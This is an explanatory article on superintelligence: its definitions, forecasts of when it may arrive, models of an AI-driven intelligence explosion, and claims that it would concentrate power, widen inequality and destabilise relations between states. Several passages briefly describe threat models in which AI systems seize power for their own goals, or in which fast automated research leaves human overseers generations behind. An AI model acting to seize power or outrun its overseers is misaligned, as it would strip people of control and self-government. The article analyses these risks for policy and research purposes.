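# Superintelligence and its claimed effects on power, inequality and relations between states

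## What is superintelligence, and what is it said to do to power and wealth?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers argue that it would concentrate power, widen inequality and make relations between states less stable, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. These claims are about what would happen if superintelligence existed. People often confuse this with the separate question of whether and when it will exist.

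The concept goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and wrote that human survival depended on building one early. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He thought this would probably happen within the twentieth century, according to quotations collected by organism.earth. It didn't, but his argument about machines designing machines doesn't depend on the date. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage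 available at Bookmate.

Much earlier, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) had defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they aren't intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

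Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It improves when more are added or they are better organised, and it suits work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, roughly as humans can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three would be able to do the same things.

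It is unclear how much collective superintelligence would gain from adding more minds. A commenter on those notes counted significant advances per scientist and found that the rate fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed bad organisation, while others in the discussion blamed a shortage of easy discoveries. The count was informal, and digital minds might coordinate far better than scientists do. Even so, research output might grow far more slowly than the number of researchers.

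Copying is probably the advantage of digital minds that matters most for questions of power. Bostrom notes in a later essay that each new copy can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that copies can share what they learn at high bandwidth, and that operators can start, halt and resume them as needed. So whoever controls one capable system, and enough compute (hardware and processing time) to run many copies of it, controls a workforce.

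### AGI, narrow systems and where the bar sits

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as capable humans, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The word "general" distinguished AGI from the narrow systems of the time, each of which did one job.

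Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme scores depth and breadth of ability separately. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) explains that a system is "competent" if it outperforms more than 50% of people, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99% and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is not a superintelligence because it is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else.

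Writers differ on how capable an AI must be to count as a superintelligence. Bostrom compares it with the best individual brains. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at roughly the level of the median human and require a superintelligence to beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a superintelligence should reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book on AI and human extinction. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI with which neither individuals nor groups could compete in any practically important domain, and call AI that is merely better overall than the smartest individuals "superhuman". Keep the Future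 Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing at the level of top experts on essentially every cognitive task, which Genewein and colleagues would place somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

The comparison with groups matters more here because governments and large companies already employ thousands of experts. A single system that only matched the cleverest individual would add little to what they can do, though many cheap copies of it would add a lot. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a system that met the highest bar would face physical and computational limits, and that nothing guarantees it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

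### Jagged ability

These definitions are harder to apply because AI has improved unevenly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Researchers call this pattern "jagged". Users can't easily tell in advance which kind of task they have.

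*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated how uneven AI systems' abilities are across eight dimensions. Language, semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts) and social cognition were among the strongest, while planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) were among the weakest. Two models from Google's Gemini 3 generation scored highest overall, but every system tested had broadly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

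AI systems can also seem more general than they are when their strengths hide their weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives the example of systems that look up documents to make up for two separate weaknesses in their memory.

All this makes it hard to set a threshold. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring systems against a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. If a system beat nearly everyone on nine faculties but fell below the median on the tenth, calling it "human-level" would understate the nine and overstate the tenth. Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to struggle in at least some real-world settings. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using human intelligence as the standard, arguing that it is a collection of specialised abilities and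 was never general.

In an early 2026 essay that Asia Times republished, the economics blogger Noah Smith concluded from the same facts that superintelligence is already here. He wrote that language models reason and handle language about as well as people do, and also have the speed and memory that computers have long had. This combination lets AI do things no human can, such as read an entire scientific literature in minutes. Smith doesn't think AI's remaining gaps disqualify it, because human abilities are uneven too. Chimpanzees, for example, have better working memory than people. His main evidence was AI's progress on the Erdős problems, a long list of mostly minor conjectures in mathematics. AI has since gone well beyond that. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated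 in a single batch.

A reader replied on Noahpinion, Smith's own site, that people don't usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system well below human level at many common-sense tasks. The reader is right about usage, since every definition above requires breadth. A more practical reason to resist Smith's label comes from his later post on Noahpinion, which observed that AI had not significantly disrupted employment and that productivity growth was decent but not amazing. If today's AI is superintelligence, its effects have so far been fairly mild, and the claims about power and wealth must concern something stronger.

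Smith's essay points out that humans came to dominate other animals without being better at everything, so AI need not be better at everything to change who controls what. This holds however superintelligence is defined. The policy researcher Helen Toner reached a similar view in a 2026 essay on AGI, a term that in her opinion stopped being useful as early as 2022. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that was fine to point at from a distance. Current systems are now inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others', so some serious people say that AGI has arrived while others put it a decade or more away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to differing definitions.

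Toner would rather name the specific milestone that is supposed to matter, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans for energy and chips. She still finds "superintelligence" usable because today's AI is far enough from it, though this defence weakens as the systems improve. Her advice is especially useful for claims about power. A general planning a coup needs AI that can replace soldiers and officials, whether or not it is called superintelligence.

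### Power, income and wealth

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration as a very small number of people making the most important decisions about the future without effective checks. They also require that the arrangement severely disempower most people and become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it, which excludes an ordinary monopoly or a dictatorship that might soon fall.

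Income is what people receive over a period, and wealth is what they own minus what they owe. Inequality in one can change without the other changing. If shares in AI companies doubled in price, for example, the gap in wealth would widen before anyone's wages changed. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that global income inequality is falling and that the three richest men in the world are together worth over $1 trillion.

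Power can change independently of both. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagined a United States where elections continue and people go along with the system because they are getting rich, while behind the scenes a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. Such a country might eliminate poverty and still lose self-government. Conversely, automation could move income from wages to dividends in a country whose voters can still remove the government and tax the gains. Wealth buys influence, so changes in wealth and power often occur together, but evidence that one has changed is not evidence that the other has.

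With those distinctions, the three claims are as follows. If superintelligence existed and obeyed its controllers, power would shift to them because they could get things done without other people's work or consent. If it could do most work more cheaply than people, income would shift from workers to the owners of AI and hardware. If one state seemed close to having it, rivals would have reason to fear being permanently weaker and might take risks to avoid that.

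All three claims assume that Good's condition holds and AI obeys its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares write about a different danger, AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for their own goals. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* explicitly considers a case in which researchers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its operators want, and those operators still gain immense power because they need other people less. Obedience may even make this problem worse, since soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders that an obedient AI would carry out. If alignment fails badly enough, the operators don't control the AI and the three claims no longer apply.

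### The chain of premises

The most dramatic version, in which one small group dominates the world, depends on five conditions. Superintelligence has to arrive, and it has to arrive too fast for others to adapt or catch up. The leader has to keep its lead, a few people have to control the system, and the existing checks on power have to fail.

Some of these links support one another. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that AI which improves AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Control by a few already has some basis in hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, though three rival companies with boards and regulators are far from a handful of unaccountable people. Rulers have always needed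 generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and citizens have been able to withhold their labour. Stead and Hobbs think AI could weaken both checks.

Each link in a chain like this lowers the probability of the whole. If each of the five had an 80% chance given the ones before it (a number chosen only for illustration), the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. The other claims depend on fewer links, or on weaker versions of them.

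| Claim | Arrival | Speed | Lasting lead | Control by few | Failure of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group dominates the world | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| A small group takes over one state | AI that replaces soldiers and officials may be enough | Helps, not needed | Only over domestic rivals | Needed | Needed |
| Income and wealth become more unequal | AI that cheaply replaces much paid work may be enough | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed if ownership is unequal | Taxes and transfers must fail to offset it |
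| Relations between states become less stable | Expecting it may be enough | Makes it worse | Fearing one may be enough | Not needed | Deterrence and diplomacy must weaken |

Hadshar makes a related distinction in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, her announcement of the article. Of the mechanisms she lists, only a huge advantage for a single developer depends on an intelligence explosion. Cheaper human labour and small groups with large AI workforces do not. Doubts about a sudden explosion therefore count heavily against the first row of the table and much less against the second and third. The last row is odd in another way, because a lasting and secure lead might end the rivalry between states. The danger would come earlier, while rivals still thought they could stop the leader.

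## Will superintelligence arrive, and when?

Forecasters usually estimate when AI will match people at most work, or fully automate some kind of work, and rarely when it will become superintelligent. A date for superintelligence therefore requires a further guess about how long the last step would take. Recent forecasts for AI that beats skilled professionals at nearly all intellectual work run from 2027 to well after 2050. Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to take the early dates seriously. However, the evidence for rapid progress is much stronger in mathematics and programming than elsewhere.

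### Surveys of researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 50% date for automating all occupations was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, notes the 69-year gap between the two dates.

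The gap between these two dates is hard to defend. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defines the first milestone as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The second definition only requires that people *could* build the machines, so the gap isn't explained by the RAND review's point that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Perhaps respondents thought of a list of puzzles when they read "every task" and of plumbers and surgeons when they read "every occupation". Because the same pool of researchers gave inconsistent answers, neither date deserves much weight by itself.

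Smaller choices in how a survey is worded and analysed also affect the results. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, while others gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. The RAND review reports that such differences in framing can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each person gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement.

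According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, more than half of the survey's participants saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Many of the researchers who gave distant dates for human-level AI therefore expected rapid progress once it arrived.

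### Panels and forecasting platforms

Panels question the same people repeatedly, which shows how their views change. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. For this panel, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

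The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives at all. Given an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance is roughly 40% by 2050, and 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. The panel's bar is also lower than superintelligence, since it requires AI to beat nine professionals in ten, while superintelligence would far exceed the best. Experts were also asked a question closer to superintelligence, about how important AI would be by 2040. They put an 11% chance on the top level of the scale, which includes the rise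 of humans.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets give earlier dates. On platforms such as Metaculus, users post probabilities and are scored once the answer is known. In markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price works as a probability. The RAND review found central estimates in the 2030s and reports that the expected wait on Metaculus's AGI questions fell from about 50 years to about five. But people who choose to forecast AI in their spare time probably expect more from it than others do. A reader made a similar point about the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, noting that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

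These groups say what they are forecasting, but the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define AGI. The Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to tell whether the prediction was right.

### Extrapolation and *AI 2027*

Another method is to find a quantity that has grown steadily and work out when it will reach a critical level. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a simple example based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, guessed that uplift was 2 at the time and that the doubling time was five months. He estimated that uplift would be 20 at what the group calls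 the "automated coder" milestone, when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the milestone around May 2028.

The same calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts instead from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value. So a big disagreement about how useful AI is today moves the date by only two years if growth stays exponential, which the model can't establish.

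A scenario describes one possible future in detail so that people can later compare it with events. In the best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a leading company automates its own research and superintelligence soon follows. The group explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was the single most likely year for this, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought it was 50% likely, were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 to be the median. The medians were later because AGI could take many decades but can't arrive before today. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder when the scenario came out.

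The group later pushed its forecast dates back. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected to news stories that made this change look dramatic. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward by more than a year, mainly because AI was completing longer programming tasks than the group had expected.

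| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last two rows concern a harder milestone, the point where a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI, so the November change is larger than the difference in dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This milestone is close to superintelligence, but it requires AI only to be better than the experts, not far better.

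Their main reason was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed, which would mean that this contribution alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

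The estimate is a weak basis for such a large revision. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and that different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation would have AI increasing the pace by only 8%. METR said the 80% was a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the change. Lifland and colleagues support their forecast with several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. But some of these also use Anthropic's figures or AI workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

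The group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Since August it has forecast the fastest progress that is technically feasible. The chance that these systems will actually exist by the end of 2027 must therefore be lower than the group's forecast, by an amount that depends on how likely a slowdown is.

### How good have the forecasts been?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd reports that he underestimated progress too. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.

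The forecasts for mathematical research were even further off. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were less cautious the following year, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November with the help of AI.

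Individual leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counts four misses among five settled predictions. Elon Musk, for example, expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete within about five years. The ledger grades the most prominent predictions on whether they came true by their deadlines, whereas Todd looks at how late predictions were and finds that what company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If so, a prediction can count as a miss in the ledger and still be more useful than one that was off by decades.

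*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in August and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. The scenario wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort, and it overestimated public attention to AI.

These results concern tests, revenue and research problems, though. As the RAND review notes, nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, because no such forecast has reached its date. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Someone who knew only the test scores would probably have guessed a much larger effect.

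### What lab leaders and sceptics say

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* Two or three thousand days would mean some time from 2030 to early 2033. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, went further in a November 2026 post called "Superintelligence is Arriving". The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reports his argument that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a turning point. In his view, the remaining limits on AI are increasingly specialised knowledge, experimentation and practical implementation rather than raw intelligence.

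Both men run organisations that need investors and recruits to believe this, which is a good reason to discount their dates. But other people in the industry say similar things against their own interests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards systems that might be impossible to control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd. Kokotajlo has a different interest. He campaigns for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down, and an early date makes his plan more urgent.

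Some sceptics doubt that current methods can produce superintelligence. Scientific American describes researchers who think that nobody yet understands intelligence well enough, and that building flexible reasoning across fields will take longer than expected. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo says the best remaining candidate for a barrier is data inefficiency, meaning that AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something new. He expects this to matter less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data, and says that AI has overcome every previous supposed barrier within a couple of years.

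Other sceptics accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that the world will change quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite the objection that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production, a point also made by those who regard AI as a "normal technology". Even if this objection is correct, superintelligence could still arrive early, with its effects following more slowly.

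Sceptics also have reputations at stake. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Wang generalises from one extraordinary proof to intelligence as a whole, but mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and train it on the ones that work. The same is true of much programming. It is much harder to check whether a diplomatic strategy was wise or an official is loyal, and the answer may take years to appear. AI would therefore probably become superhuman at mathematics first even if general superiority were decades away, so the proof alone doesn't show whether general superiority will come early or late.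 Results in fields with slower or vaguer feedback are better evidence of the timing.

Forecasting world events is one such field, with feedback arriving only after weeks or months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance, whereas in early 2025 they had won clearly. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. So the improvement extends beyond proofs and code, but in forecasting it has only brought AI level with experts.

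Progress in ordinary office work looks steadier and slower. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI produced work of at least minimally sufficient quality roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The gains were broad, with few sudden jumps. If the trend continues, AI will meet that standard on most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, though the standard is far below the best human work.

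Scientists, whose work a superintelligence would have to surpass, still use AI mainly as an assistant. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for research. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests for help in carrying out research, for example to check or revise the output. These figures measure how scientists use the models, which may be capable of more. But if experiments and checking still need people, that will limit how much AI can speed up research.

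Reliability is another problem because small error rates compound over long pieces of work. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% for 2030. At 97%, a system that had to get 20 such tasks right in a row, with no chance to correct its mistakes, would succeed about 54% of the time. At 88%, it would succeed about 8% of the time. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real ones probably cluster in the harder tasks. Even so, AI that excels at mathematics but fails at some ordinary office work doesn't yet meet a definition that requires superiority across nearly all intellectual tasks.

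AI's general abilities are improving alongside its mathematics, but they are well behind. Full superintelligence will therefore probably arrive later than AI that is superhuman at mathematics and code, unless that AI helps to produce it. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so it may be one of the easier kinds of work to check. This is why the AI Futures Project pays so much attention to when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and why it expects the other developments it forecasts to follow so soon after.

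## Could AI that improves AI bring it about suddenly?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI companies might soon set one off, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

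Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run many copies of them and expand its research workforce without hiring anyone. These copies find better training methods and more efficient code, which produce AI that is more capable or needs less computing power. The same chips can then support a better or larger workforce, so the next improvement comes sooner. Today's companies have a weaker version of this loop because most of the judgement still comes from people, whose numbers grow slowly. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take time to manufacture.

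AI could provide an enormous research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, much of which presumably serves customers. But even 1% of that capacity would equal 200,000 researchers.

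### Why speed matters for power

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both sped up tenfold and the follower stayed six months behind, the gap would grow from half a year of progress at today's pace to five years. Ord's concern about winner-take-all outcomes rests on this arithmetic, which doesn't establish whether a leader could keep such a gap or use it.

Speed also leaves everyone else less time to react. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

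Faster AI progress would do more than make the same events happen sooner, because people would still think at their usual speed, and courts, elections and regulators would keep their timetables. A company or government agency with private access to new systems could therefore get several generations of AI ahead of the people who supervise it.

### The growth equation

Models of an intelligence explosion usually represent the quality of AI software by a quantity A and assume that it grows like this:

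dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate of change of A, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so successive doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

| Value of r | Length of each doubling | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | Slower than exponential |
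| 1 | Same as the last | Exponential |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter than the last | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | 50% shorter than the last | Faster than exponential |

When r is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms but doesn't stop. When r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and treats the singularity as a sign that the model must fail before that point.

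The exponent comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles their progress. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Jones was writing about human researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the computing power available, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it. Let A measure that efficiency. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

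dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Chan and colleagues use the same model but define r as λ/β, which they call the "returns to research effort". The ratio and Ord's exponent cross 1 at the same point, but their values aren't generally comparable. For example, if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and the exponent 1.3.

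Chan and colleagues take the ratio from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The ratio and the exponent are both about 1.39 only because β is close to 1. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If each doubling took 76% as long as the last, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This calculation assumes full automation from the start and no other bottlenecks.

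The estimates behind it are shaky. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers working at once multiplies their progress by 2.6. Jones's model, as Ord presents it, allows no λ above 1. Historical data probably constrain the ratio better than either number alone. Keeping the ratio but setting λ to 1 would lengthen the 17 months to about 23. A ratio below 1 would matter far more, because it would remove the acceleration.

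The estimates may also be biased, though not all in the same direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, so Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to software may have come from hardware. This would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

A more basic difficulty is that the derivation requires A to measure how many AI researchers a chip can run, whereas existing estimates measure how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Nobody knows how closely the two correspond. Ord adds that growth in efficiency means more labour, which isn't the same as more intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

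### Compute, data and slow work

β and λ represent diminishing returns: ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. The simple equation leaves out several other frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss.

AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to carry out experiments. If their number grew tenfold on the same hardware, each would have at most a tenth as much for experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It might if small experiments are informative enough. Researchers already extrapolate from very small ones, but it is unclear how reliable this is at the scale of the best models.

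Data may also run short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Where results are quick to check, developers can get around this by training models on their own successful attempts, as they do in mathematics and programming. That includes much of AI research but less of biology.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do 10% of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. Theoretical work has found that an explosion is still possible if automation keeps advancing fast enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

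Finally, some work takes a long time regardless of who does it. A large training run can last three months or more, although developers can avoid some of the waiting by improving an existing model. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated a search for discoveries in which intelligence helped to choose what to test but couldn't shorten the tests. With perfect choices, the search took 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took 100 times as long. Luuk built the delay into the simulation, so the result illustrates the argument but doesn't show how often real research works this way.

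The delay matters less for AI research, where most tests run on computers, than for developing drugs or weapons. An explosion might therefore produce AI far better than people at programming, persuasion and planning well before it produced much new physical technology.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation assumes that improvement is continuous, so that slightly better AI immediately begins making itself better still. The calculation that gives a tenfold pace after 17 months also gives an infinitely large A after about 19 months, which Chan and colleagues recognise is impossible.

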